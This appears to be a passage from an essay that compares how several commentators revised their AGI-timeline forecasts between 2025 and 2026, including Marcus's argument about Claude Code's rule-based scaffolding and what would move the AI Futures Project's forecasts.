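| Author | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 (June); AGI in a decade or two (December) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
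| Marcus | AGI by 2027 "remote" (September) | Radical advances could be a decade or more away (April) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects over decades (April) | Narayanan still expects a long period of adaptation |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coding by about early 2028 (June) | Automated coding by mid-2028 (April) |

Patel repeated his explanation for the failed pilots when he defended his new forecast, but he had changed his view of how soon AI would overcome that weakness. The essay announcing the change, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws on AI's success in mathematics. He now takes seriously the route through automated AI research, which he had found implausible in December. So he can still think that pilots failed because AI lacked an important ability, while no longer treating this as a reason to expect AGI late.

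Marcus made a concession about AI's usefulness but not about AGI timelines. Ten days after he listed reasons for caution, he called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM". In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that it succeeded because Anthropic had surrounded its language model with explicit rules, not because the model was larger. His evidence was leaked source code, including a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, where the program uses if-then rules to choose what to do next. He regards this as neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and older rule-based methods that he has long recommended. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the industry's turn to such tools "absolute vindication".

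The leaked code is weak support for that conclusion. Large programs of all kinds contain long chains of if-then rules, and one sympathetic reader pointed out that developers had put such rules around language models since GPT-3. The timing also weakens Marcus's argument, because Claude Code had been on sale for months before the new models of November 2025 apparently made it much more useful. Anthropic kept improving the surrounding program too, so the models and the program probably both contributed.

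If Marcus is right, however, failed pilots are less discouraging. Ordinary engineering around a model would have turned a frustrating product into a very valuable one within about a year, and companies could do the same for other kinds of work without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. He still thinks trustworthy AI needs more than this, and rules are only the first of four parts in the research programme he set out in 2020, which also calls for better knowledge, reasoning and world models.

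Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly restated their position. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. For example, few people foresaw how many would use chatbots as companions, and the widespread election manipulation that many expected had not happened. Fast growth in coding revenue doesn't contradict their position, and two years of evidence is a weak test of a forecast that spans decades.

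Kokotajlo moved his date later during 2025 and then earlier again in April 2026, mainly because of progress in coding agents. When a reader asked what else would change the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a member of the group mentioned the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. The member did not mention returns on corporate pilots.
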